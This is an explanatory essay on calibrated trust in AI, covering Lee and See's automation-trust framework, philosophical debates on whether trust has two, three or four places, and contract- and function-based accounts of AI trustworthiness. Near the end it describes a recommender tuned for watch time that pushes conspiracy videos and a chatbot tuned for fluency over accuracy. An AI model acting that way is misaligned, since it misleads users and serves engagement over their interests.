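# Can calibrated trust in AI be defined independently of culture, domain and individual?

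## What does it mean for trust in an AI system to be calibrated?

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. For example, someone who expects a translation program to make few mistakes has calibrated trust if it makes few, and trusts it too much if it makes many. The idea comes from research on automation in workplaces and industry, where designers wanted operators to know when to leave a task to a machine and when to take over. It has since spread to medical diagnosis, law enforcement, investment and chatbots. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) describe it as still the dominant way to frame research on decisions people make with AI.

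The definition of calibrated trust doesn't refer to any country, profession or type of person, so it seems it should apply to everyone. Applying it is harder because what a system can do depends on the task, and people use the same system for different tasks and have different habits of trusting.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers take most of their vocabulary from a review article, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person. Trust is not involved when the outcome is certain or nobody stands to lose anything.

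Lee and See define trust as an attitude. An older and very widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), makes it an intention, namely the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Recent papers sometimes confuse the two definitions. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), for example, attributes the willingness definition to Lee and See, who quote it but choose a different one. Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this chain, trust is an attitude, and reliance, meaning that a person acts on a system's output or leaves a task to it, is a behaviour.

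People's reliance on an AI system does not always match their trust in it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and automation that takes more effort to set up than it saves. An office worker with ten minutes to a deadline may also paste in an AI assistant's summary that she does not much trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people to calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Yet Benk and Sokol observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions.

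Trustworthiness is whatever makes a system worth trusting. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating trust as a state of the user's mind and trustworthiness as a matter of system properties such as competence and reliability. Not everyone accepts that trustworthiness depends on the system alone.

### Misuse and disuse

Two kinds of failure gave researchers a reason to care about all this. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named them misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is its neglect or underuse. (They kept a separate word, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without regard to its effect on the people doing it.)

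Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse comes from Zuboff's fieldwork in the 1980s on the computerisation of industrial plants, where some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. One operator told Zuboff that he was used to judging a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and was uneasy at being moved away from both. In both cases, an outsider can see whether people relied on the automation, but not why. Lee and See's explanation is trust, though the boiler operator's remark suggests that losing familiar evidence may have been a large part of why mill operators rejected the controllers.

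Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms rather than stubbornness. False alarms are more common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) restates disuse and misuse as departures from what a rational decision maker would do. Disuse is ignoring an aid when relying on it would bring the greatest gain or the smallest loss, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would do so. This standard involves gains and losses, whereas the standard for calibrated trust involves only capability. A doctor can therefore have an accurate view of what a diagnostic program can do and still be right to ignore it, if its rare errors are very harmful.

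### From Muir to Lee and See

The idea of trust calibration predates Lee and See, who cite earlier work for it, although *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) credits them with coining the term. In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how people come to trust machines and how designers might calibrate that trust. Drawing on studies of trust between people, she suggested that people trust automation that is predictable and dependable and that gives them faith it will behave well in unfamiliar conditions. Lee and Moray then had volunteers run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant in which parts occasionally failed, and in 1994 described calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capability. Lee and See adopted that definition and added a notion of resolution from Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998).

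Lee and See show this in a diagram, with the automation's capability (also labeled trustworthiness) on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse. Points below it represent what Lee and See call distrust and later writers usually call undertrust, which may lead to disuse.

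Drawing the diagonal assumes that trust and capability can be put on a common scale, but five out of seven on a trust questionnaire is not the same thing as 71 per cent accuracy. A study also needs data on both. For *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. They excluded, for example, studies that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation, since nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. Even among the 96, they found that weak measurement often limited what the results could show.

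Lee and See use four terms for the match between trust and capability. For example, if an AI assistant correctly answers 80 per cent of a shopkeeper's questions about sales tax, her trust is well calibrated when she expects about eight right answers in ten. She overtrusts the assistant if she expects ten and undertrusts it if she expects five.

Resolution is how finely her trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the company behind the assistant replaces its model, and the share of right answers rises from 60 to 90 per cent, while the share she expects rises only from 74 to 76. Averaged over the two periods, her expectation matches the assistant's accuracy, at 75 per cent, but she overtrusts it by 14 points in the first period and undertrusts it by 14 in the second.

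Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions. If an AI assistant writes good letters to suppliers but gets customs codes wrong, a shopkeeper whose trust is functionally specific will send the letters as written and check the codes. A shopkeeper whose trust is less specific will apply one overall opinion of the assistant to both tasks. Laboratory evidence on how well people make this distinction is mixed. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But Muir and Moray, in *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation* (1996), found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component. Present-day assistants offer many functions through one chat window, which probably makes them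 more like the single component than the independent controllers.

Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time and between situations. If the assistant's web search fails for an afternoon and it answers from outdated training data, trust with high temporal specificity drops for the afternoon and then recovers. Lee and Moray's analysis of their pasteurisation data suggested that trust lags behind events in the way a first-order differential equation describes. The simplest equation of that kind is

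dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

where T is trust, C is capability and τ is a time constant. A small τ means high temporal specificity. If capability falls suddenly from 90 to 50 and τ is ten questions, then after ten more questions trust still stands at about 65, and the user has overtrusted the assistant all the way down. Real trust is less tidy than this. Lee and See note that it may not recover fully when reliability improves, because an operator who has switched to manual control no longer sees the automation working.

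### What "independent" could mean

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) found that a quarter of the articles in its core dataset cite Lee and See. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), most authors cite them for the terms above, although their article also models how context and the system's characteristics affect trust. That model matters a good deal for whether calibrated trust can be the same for everyone.

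The definition of trust already refers to an individual's goals and a situation, and Lee and See explicitly say that trust depends on the trustee, the trustor and the context of the trustor's goals. Yet the horizontal axis of their diagram shows only the automation's capability. The definition and the diagram are consistent if "capability" means capability to achieve this person's goals in this situation. Lee and See come close to saying this when they tie performance to the operator's goals and call trust task- and situation-dependent. On this reading, one system has many positions on the axis. For example, an assistant that drafts contracts may be excellent for someone who wants readable prose but poor for someone who needs an enforceable contract.

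Lee and See set all this within three kinds of context: individual, organisational and cultural. The individual context includes a person's general propensity to trust and their history with the system, and the organisational context includes reputation and gossip. They define culture as a set of norms and expectations that come from shared education and experience. It covers differences between nations, such as how far people trust strangers, and between groups of workers. In one study they cite, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

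The claim that calibrated trust is independent of culture, domain and individual could mean several things. One is that the same form of definition applies to everyone, so that trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability, regardless of who trusts it or for what purpose. A much stronger reading is that the same level of trust in a given system is correct for everyone. A third is that the same questionnaire or test can measure how well calibrated anyone's trust is.

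The same definition of calibrated trust can apply to everyone even if the correct level of trust varies and people report the same trust differently. Suppose an assistant translates medical leaflets well into Spanish and badly into Somali. A nurse who needs Spanish and a nurse who needs Somali can both have calibrated trust by the same definition, while the first trusts the assistant a great deal and the second hardly at all. Now suppose two nurses both need Spanish and both expect nine leaflets in ten to be right. One may circle 7 on a seven-point trust scale and the other 5, because she avoids the ends of scales. Their scores would then differ even though the correct level of trust is the same for both. Even a scale that measured trust perfectly would not prove that everyone ought to get the same score.

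Lee and See's account supports using the same form of definition for calibrated trust across cultures, domains and individuals, but gives reasons to doubt that the same level of trust is calibrated in every case. On measurement, they warn that findings about trust in automation from one culture may need checking before they are applied to another.

### What people do trust and what they should trust

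Lee and See include almost every factor in their model of context because it affects how much people trust. Evidence of this causal effect does not settle the normative question of whether the factor also changes how much people should trust. Lee and See make a similar distinction when they discuss theories of trust as rational calculation. They find these theories useful for evaluating the normative level of trust but doubt that they describe how trust develops.

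Gossip can change how much people trust a system without changing how much trust it deserves. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, rumours that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing, although the alarm itself had not improved. Bad weather and poor maintenance, by contrast, can degrade the automation's performance and so lower the amount of trust it deserves, whether or not anyone notices.

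Studies by Dzindolet and her colleagues show how large an effect a purely causal factor may have on reliance. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one study they saw an automated detector's verdict before they answered. They erred 27 per cent of the time when the detector was wrong and 13 per cent when it was right, so they erred more by following it than by ignoring it. In other studies they saw the verdict only after answering, and at the end chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the shift from misuse to disuse to the timing of the verdict. Because the studies were separate and measured reliance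 differently, comparing them does not prove that timing was the cause. But if it was, it changed how people used the detector without changing how accurate the detector was.

The same reasoning applies to personality and culture. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) points out that people can judge the same AI technology differently, and that some judge it inaccurately. If two people have the same goals in the same situation, and the system would serve both equally well, but they trust it to different degrees, then at most one of them has calibrated trust. The group that trusts more is not necessarily wrong. For example, in one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent.

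Some definitions make it impossible to distinguish trust from calibrated trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, defines trust as "calibrated reliance shaped by user attributes, task context and perceived system qualities". This defines an attitude as a behaviour, and makes both the causes of trust and its correctness part of its meaning. Under this definition, a student who believes everything ChatGPT produces does not trust it too much, because uncalibrated trust does not count as trust.

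Other factors are harder to sort. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Lee and See explain this by self-confidence, which seems only to influence how much drivers trust the aid, not how much trust is warranted. But a driver who knows the streets also has a good alternative to the aid, and Dzindolet and colleagues argue that an aid's reliability can be judged only against a standard of performance. An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time helps a visitor who would otherwise be right half the time, but following it makes a resident who would otherwise be right 95 per cent of the time less accurate.

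## Is trust always trust to do something, in some setting?

The nurses and shopkeepers in the examples above trust an assistant to do a particular thing, such as translate a leaflet into Spanish or answer a question about sales tax. Many philosophers think all trust ultimately has this form. Others think that trusting someone to do a particular thing comes from simply trusting them. The dispute matters for calibration because trust can match a system's capability only if it is trust to do something the system may or may not be able to do.

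### Two places or three

Philosophers distinguish two-place trust, in which A trusts B, from three-place trust, in which A trusts B to do a particular task. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Horsburgh first distinguished the two in 1960. Someone may trust a neighbour to water a plant, for instance, but not to look after a daughter.

Most philosophers who write about trust treat the three-place form as basic. Hardin uses the formula "A trusts B to do X", Hawley calls trust primarily a relation between two people and a task, and Holton (1994) took the same view. Baier, whose 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* began the modern discussion, also gives trust three places, but her third is a valued thing that one person leaves in another's care. This fits the case of a parent who leaves a child with a babysitter. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual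 Trust*, repeats Walker's objection that people also trust their friends to be honest, and that it is hard to say what they have left in their friends' care when they do.

People do say they trust someone without mentioning a task. Hawley explains this using the three-place form. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To trust them in general is to rely on them to meet whatever commitments they may have.

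Faulkner's case against the three-place view starts from infants. Baier herself had required that an account of trust not depend on concepts a child lacks. An infant trusts its mother without thinking of any task, so Faulkner concludes that two-place trust must come first. Domenicucci and Holton, who had changed his mind by 2017, compare trust with love and friendship. Hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as his loving her for this and for that, and they suggest that trust may be similar.

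The argument from the infant is stronger than the comparison with love, which persuades only those who already think trust and love are alike. A defender of the three-place view can reply that they differ on this point. But both arguments concern whether general trust explains trust to do something, or the reverse. Neither gives a way to judge whether general trust is correct without asking what the trusted party does. The shopkeeper with one overall opinion of her AI assistant may well have trust that does not break down into tasks, but judging whether that trust is calibrated still requires knowing what she uses the assistant for.

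*Trust within Limits* defends a compromise whose basic form is "X trusts Y in domain D". A domain, such as tax law, is usually broader than a task, such as answering one question about it. The paper argues that only a domain-specific view of trust explains how trust relates to distrust and to trustworthiness. This form may also fit AI assistants better than either rival, since few people adopt a separate attitude to each request they type.

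### Context as a fourth place

*Contextual Trust*, Kearns's undergraduate thesis at Stanford, argues that the three-place relation "A trusts B to do X" leaves out context. Kearns lent his car to an English friend who had just got an American driving licence. The friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco and nearly hit the oncoming traffic. He had got his licence in a suburb, which had not prepared him for driving in a city. Kearns now lets him drive alone in their own neighbourhood, but not in the city or in a torrential rainstorm. So there is no plain yes or no answer to whether Kearns trusts his friend to drive his car, although a three-place relation requires one. Kearns therefore adds a place for context: A trusts B to do X in C.

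He gives two conditions for this relation. In context C, A must take an unquestioning attitude to whether B will do X, and A must treat B's doing X as a means to one of A's ends. He adapts the first condition from Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*.

Nguyen defines trusting something to perform a function as having an attitude of not questioning that it will. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its job and to deflect questions about whether it will. An experienced climber trusts her rope in this sense because she doesn't have to think about its strength. A novice halfway up the wall depends on the rope just as much but still worries about it, even if he knows that modern ropes do not break in normal use. One training method builds this trust by having novices jump off repeatedly until falling bores them. This trust comes in degrees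 and can survive an occasional doubt. Someone who trusts a friend's knowledge of films may question one claim about a cast and go on accepting the rest.

Kearns adds the second condition because of a counterexample in which a despot tells an aide, who despises him, that he is about to invade a neighbouring country. The aide believes it at once and is too frightened to question it, but it would be odd to say that the aide trusts the despot to invade, because the aide dreads the invasion. Lee and See's definition ties trust to the truster's goals, so it excludes the case for much the same reason.

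An unquestioning attitude, however, differs from an estimate of reliability, which complicates calibration. Nguyen imagines a researcher, Esi, who studies the fallibility of memory and accepts that her own is fallible, but acts on each particular memory without question. Similarly, a chatbot user could know that one answer in twenty is wrong and still accept every answer. Her expectation matches the chatbot's accuracy, so she is well calibrated by the previous section's test. She also trusts it completely in Nguyen's sense, and whether she should do that depends partly on how much a wrong answer could harm her.

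Kearns allows the context, C, to contain facts about A, A's beliefs about B and X, and A's beliefs about how B has done at X in other contexts. It may include a prejudice that A is unaware of, or the colour of B's shirt if that affects A's trust, but not facts about B that A does not know. This list is reasonable for explaining when people trust, but it leaves out too much for judging whether they are right to. When Kearns first lent the car, the most important fact was that his friend was not ready for city driving, which Kearns did not know. His rules exclude that fact from C, yet it made his trust excessive. Anyone judging calibration has to include the streets, the rain and the friend's actual skill in C, whatever Kearns believed about them.

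Kearns gives two reasons for keeping the context C separate from the action X. He trusts his friend to drive in the suburbs but not in the city. A critic might say that these are two different actions, so a finer description of X makes C redundant and three places are enough. Kearns answers first that some contextual factors cannot be part of the action. If he believes that his friend is careful, that belief is not part of the friend's driving. Second, a separate place for context is easier to handle, because a description of an action can grow without end. "Brutus killed Caesar" can be expanded to include the location, the weapon and other details, and it is hard to know when to stop.

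The first answer is correct but does not help with calibration. Kearns's beliefs about his friend do not belong in a description of the driving, but they also do not affect how well his friend drives. The city and the rain do affect it, and they fit easily into the description. Some facts about A affect the result too. If a chatbot answers vague questions worse than precise ones, then how A writes is part of the task. To work out how much trust is correct, we have to include the setting, but it can go in either X or C. Either way, we still have to decide when to stop adding details.

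The fourth place is still useful as a reminder to state the setting. Kearns would trust someone to carry an ornate tea kettle to the dining room, but not while his baby cousins are running around at knee height. Most people would call the action "carrying the kettle" in both cases, which makes it easy to forget the cousins. A company makes the same kind of omission when it describes its AI model as good at summarising documents but has tried it only on short documents in English.

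### Why more places do not mean relativism

How much to trust a system can depend on the task and the setting without being a matter of opinion. The right dose of a children's painkiller depends on the child's weight, but a parent can still be wrong about the dose for a child of a given weight. Likewise, there can be a correct level of trust in Kearns's friend to drive a particular car through San Francisco on a wet night, even though there may be no correct level of trust in him as a driver in general.

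Relativism is the further claim that the correct level of trust varies with who is judging, even when the truster, trustee, task and setting are all fixed. Neither the three-place nor the four-place view implies this. Kearns comes close to it when he says that A is the final judge of whether A trusts B and that A's state cannot be incorrect. This is best read as meaning that nobody else can overrule A on that question. He can hardly mean that A's trust is always deserved, since he withdrew his own trust after the near miss in San Francisco.

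The correct level of trust also doesn't necessarily change whenever one of the places in the relation does. The relation includes A, the one who trusts, because trust is always somebody's, but two people who need the same thing done in the same setting might still be right to trust a system equally.

Specifying the task and setting can also resolve an apparent disagreement. If one colleague says that an AI assistant deserves trust and another says that it doesn't, they disagree only if they mean the same task, and the first may be thinking of drafting emails while the second is thinking of checking contracts.

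### Can anyone trust an AI system?

All this assumes that B can be a machine. Many philosophers deny this because they distinguish trust from mere reliance. Nguyen takes the distinction from Baier and illustrates it with a lecturer whose colleague walks past the door every day at five to twelve, which the lecturer starts to treat as the signal to go and teach. If the colleague fails to appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and forgot, the lecturer would feel betrayed. Baier took the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust, and held that people can at most rely on objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists vulnerability to betrayal as a requirement of trust.

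Philosophers disagree about what makes betrayal possible. Baier thought it was goodwill, because to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards you. Hawley thinks it is commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her example of someone who regularly eats the leftovers of a colleague who brings too much lunch to work. That person is only relying on the colleague, but if the two make plans to eat together, the reliance begins to look like trust. A shelf makes no commitments, so someone whose shelf collapses under a vase has no reason to feel betrayed by it.

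Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument against trust in AI that views like these support. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motivations, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. On this argument, it makes no sense to call them untrustworthy either, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. Zanotti and colleagues find versions of the argument in 2020 papers by Ryan and Hatherley. Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

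The argument is weakest where it relies on goodwill. O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for being professional, without expecting goodwill. Holton observed that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, gives the sceptics a better premise, which is that trust functions to help people overcome their vulnerabilities, and for this it is important that those they trust respond to being trusted. Al accepts that animals and institutions could respond in this way but argues that narrow AI systems cannot, and concludes that people should direct their trust to those who can respond to it and whom they can hold responsible.

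The restriction to narrow AI matters more now than when Al wrote. Suppose a user tells a general-purpose assistant that a visa application depends on its answer, and the assistant checks the rules again. Its behaviour has changed because someone is depending on it, which looks something like responsiveness. A sceptic can still deny that the assistant treats the user's dependence as a reason, and can point out that nobody could sensibly hold it responsible for a wrong answer.

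Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply to the sceptics by appealing to ordinary usage. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that has not passed a safety test in years. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal and cars cannot betray anyone, all these people are mistaken, and the sceptic has to explain why so many make the mistake. Kelp and Simion also doubt that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, since believers trust a God who they think could never betray them. Finally, they question whether machines are incapable of betrayal, because an AI system has a function and so there is something it ought to do.

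Ordinary usage is weak evidence here. Zanotti and colleagues point out that people use "trust" and "rely on" more or less interchangeably, and may say that they trust their bathroom scale and rely on their cardiologist. A sceptic can therefore say that drivers who claim to trust their car only mean that they rely on it.

Nguyen has a reply that does not depend on the word. Another driver swerved across a country highway and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of the average driver's goodwill, but he could no longer stop being suspicious of them. He had lost something other than reliance or a belief in goodwill. People who have lived through earthquakes describe a similar change in their attitude to the ground, though they still have to walk on it.

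Nguyen's explanation is that people build some things so closely into their own thinking and acting that they stop checking them. When one of these fails, they react as they would to a failing memory or a shaking hand. So a phone that starts to scroll at random can feel like a betrayal, while a collapsing bookshelf is only annoying. Goldberg suggests that people really feel betrayed by the manufacturer. Nguyen answers that a climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope wants to know what the rope has been through, not what its maker intended. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) likewise describes a basic kind of trust that people can have in objects, artefacts and their own faculties.

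Nguyen thinks there are at least two forms of trust, one of which only agents can receive, so Baier, Hawley and Al could all be right about that form. A patient may be unable to trust a diagnostic program as she trusts her doctor, but still trust it as she trusts her eyesight. Zanotti and colleagues also separate trust in AI from trust in people, but they think trust in AI depends on fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy as well as reliability.

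### If the sceptics are right

Even if nobody can, strictly speaking, trust an AI system, designers would still want people to know when to use one. Ryan, whom Zanotti and colleagues quote, proposes that we speak of reliable AI instead of trustworthy AI. The corresponding goal for users is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system to do X in C if and only if it is reliable enough at X in C. This relation has the same places as trust. Goldberg defines relying on something to do X as acting on the supposition that it will do X, and he explicitly includes artefacts.

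The change does affect what researchers should measure. Expectations come in degrees, but a person either relies on something or does not, as Hawley notes (cited by Nguyen). If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, a person's estimate of its accuracy can match that figure, but a single act of reliance cannot. Her reliance over many occasions can still be better or worse, depending on how often she accepts the system's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Someone can estimate the accuracy well and still rely on the system badly. For example, a radiologist may correctly expect a program to misread one scan in ten without knowing which scans it has misread.

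Most research on calibrated trust would still be useful if it dropped the word "trust". Lee and See's definition mentions goals, uncertainty and vulnerability, but not goodwill or betrayal. It resembles what Faulkner calls predictive trust, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as reliance together with a belief that the other party will do what is needed. If the other party fails to do it, it is appropriate to feel disappointed but not betrayed. Sceptics can accept that people have this attitude to machines and that it may be too strong or too weak. They would add that trust in the people behind a machine is a separate matter. A hospital may rely on a diagnostic program and trust the supplier to report its faults. The supplier can betray that trust by hiding a fault, even if the program has so far made no mistakes.

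## Is trustworthiness a property of the AI system alone?

A hospital choosing a diagnostic program would benefit if the program's trustworthiness depended only on the program. The supplier could then publish a figure for it, and a doctor's trust would be calibrated when it matched that figure. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trustworthiness in roughly this way, as "a property intrinsic to the trustee".

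A property can belong to a thing and still depend on something else. A key can open a front door, but it loses that ability if the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed. Most accounts of trustworthy AI similarly make trustworthiness depend on something outside the system, but they disagree about what that is.

### Trustworthy to a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines an AI model as trustworthy to a contract C if it is capable of maintaining C. A contract is an explicit or implicit statement of what someone is trusting the model to do, such as predict correctly, protect private data or treat two ethnic groups alike. The idea of a contract comes from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant. Jacovi et al. like the word partly because it implies that the developer is obliged to keep the agreement.

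On this definition, a model can be judged trustworthy only with respect to a specific contract. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals to the user. For example, a credit model might correctly judge 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. It would fail a contract requiring 90 per cent accuracy across all applicants, but meet one requiring that accuracy for salaried applicants alone.

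The contract also has to include the context. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rarer features, so Jacovi and Miller treat the context as part of the contract. Someone also has to decide how many errors the contract allows. A program that misreads one scan in fifty maintains a contract to read scans correctly only if the contract allows that error rate.

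Some contracts do not even specify how to measure whether a model meets them. Jacovi and Miller point out that fairness has several formal measures, such as demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups) and equal error rates. Each captures a different part of what people mean by fairness, and no model can satisfy all of them. A contract such as "do not discriminate" is therefore too vague to test until someone chooses a measure.

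Once the contract states the task, the setting and the standard, whether the model can meet it is a matter of fact. But the contract comes from outside the model, and different people may have good reasons to want different contracts.

### The user's idea of good reasoning

Whether a model is trustworthy is a separate question from whether a user's trust in it is warranted, which depends on what caused that trust. Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of warranted trust. The extrinsic source is the model's behaviour, such as its test results, much as patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The intrinsic source is how the model reaches its decisions, much as people trust a doctor who cites respectable studies.

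The intrinsic source, taken literally, makes trustworthiness relative to the user. According to Jacovi and Miller, a model is more trustworthy when its observable decision process matches "user priors", the user's existing views about what that process should be. Suppose a skin-cancer program relies on the outline of a mole. One dermatologist thinks this is the right thing to look at, and another thinks colour matters more. The program would be more trustworthy for the first, although it gives both the same diagnoses.

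That result conflicts with Jacovi and Miller's definition, under which only the model's capability counts. They can avoid the conflict because they count a prior as relevant only if it is useful to upholding the contract. Their example is the belief that a model should not base its decisions on the number of commas in a text. If commas are irrelevant to the right answer, a model that ignores them will do better on new texts, whether or not any user has thought about commas. So a prior's usefulness depends on the task.

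Whether a user can recognise a trustworthy model by inspecting it does depend on the user. Jacovi and Miller note that a layperson with no views about how experts should do a task cannot gain intrinsic trust in a model that does it, even if the model is a small decision tree that she can follow step by step. The tree may still do the task very well. A program could also diagnose better than any doctor by using features that no doctor would think to look at. It would violate everyone's priors but still fulfil a contract to diagnose correctly.

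The way a model reasons matters in its own right when the contract is about reasoning. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy from facial traits in photographs, such as the curvature of the mouth. They argue that a judge who sentenced people on this basis would violate their right to due process, so the network's accuracy does not make its output trustworthy. The argument is convincing, but it fits badly with their description of trustworthiness as intrinsic, because the objection to the network comes from what a fair trial requires.

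### Obligations from functions

Jacovi and Miller allow a contract to contain any useful function, but Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, want to explain which demands on a system are legitimate. Companies and governments have published many lists of properties that make AI trustworthy, such as safety, fairness and explainability, without explaining why those properties belong there. Simion and Kelp argue that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its functions.

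Some functions come from the designer's intentions. Fulfilling these functions is not enough to make a system trustworthy, because the design may be bad. Simion and Kelp imagine two cancer-diagnosis programs, one whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours and one designed to crash whenever it encounters one. Both work as designed, but neither is as trustworthy as a program that recognises such tumours.

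Simion and Kelp therefore add functions that come from history, which philosophers call etiological functions. The heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Knives have the function of cutting for a similar reason. Cancer-diagnosis programs still exist partly because such programs recognise tumours, so one that cannot do so fails to meet an obligation, whatever its designers intended. When a program's designed function conflicts with its etiological function, the etiological function takes priority.

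A system's code therefore does not alone determine how trustworthy it is. Suppose a company sells one copy of a translation model as a medical interpreter and another as a practice partner for language learners. Both might translate instructions for a medicine equally badly, but perhaps only the interpreter's errors would breach an obligation. General-purpose assistants are harder to judge because people use them for letters, programming, companionship and cheating on homework, and it isn't obvious which of these uses create obligations.

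Functions also create obligations only under normal conditions. In a later reply to their critics, Kelp and Simion mention a car's GPS unit that nobody installs. It never guides anyone, but it breaks no obligation, because it ought to guide drivers only when it is working normally in a car. People may have to decide how much to trust a system when conditions are not normal in this sense. For example, a diagnostic program might meet all its obligations and still deserve little trust in a clinic with an outdated scanner.

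### Trustworthy to do X, and trustworthy in general

Simion and Kelp distinguish between being trustworthy to do a particular thing and being trustworthy in general. A system is trustworthy to do a particular thing to the degree that it is disposed to meet its obligation to do it. Whether someone can truthfully call the system simply "trustworthy" also depends on the context of the conversation. The context determines which actions matter and how strong the disposition has to be.

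Let t(x, φ) be the degree to which system x is trustworthy to do φ. In the simplest case, the sentence "x is trustworthy" is true in context c if

t(x, φ) ≥ θ(c, φ) for every φ in Φ(c)

where Φ(c) is the set of actions that matter in c, and θ(c, φ) is the threshold for each action. (Simion and Kelp also allow for several alternative sets, so that there can be more than one way to be trustworthy.)

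Speakers' practical interests help determine which actions count when they call someone or something trustworthy. In Simion and Kelp's example, a doctor's patients may have different actions in mind from the hospital's stakeholders when they call her a trustworthy physician. A diagnostic program might score 0.97 for spotting tumours and 0.80 for putting urgent cases first. Radiologists who sort the cases themselves, and require 0.95 for spotting tumours, can truly call the program trustworthy. But if a night team also needs it to sort cases, and requires 0.90 for that, they can truly say that it is not trustworthy.

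The word "trustworthy" works here like "tall", since a man of a given height may be tall among jockeys but not among basketball players. To check their calibration, the teams should compare their expectations with the two scores rather than with the general verdict.

Simion and Kelp use the same approach to explain why the official lists do not fit every system equally well. A credit-scoring system probably has an obligation to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic program may have no such obligation to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. The argument about patients seems hasty, since a patient might understand a simple explanation well enough to ask for a second opinion.

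### The recommender and the credit model

In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Carter (2023) tests their account on YouTube's recommender, which suggests what to watch next. YouTube optimises it to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue, and researchers have linked this to its tendency to recommend conspiracy videos out of proportion to what people search for. If the recommender's function is to keep people watching, and it does this as well as possible, then it is maximally trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account. Carter considers this unacceptable because the recommender is clearly untrustworthy.

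Simion and Kelp could avoid this result by counting only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as recognising tumours or faces. But then AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that solves coding problems, would fare no better than the recommender, because its function is to produce useful code. Carter says the same of early-2023 ChatGPT, which he describes as optimised for fluent conversation even at the expense of accuracy.

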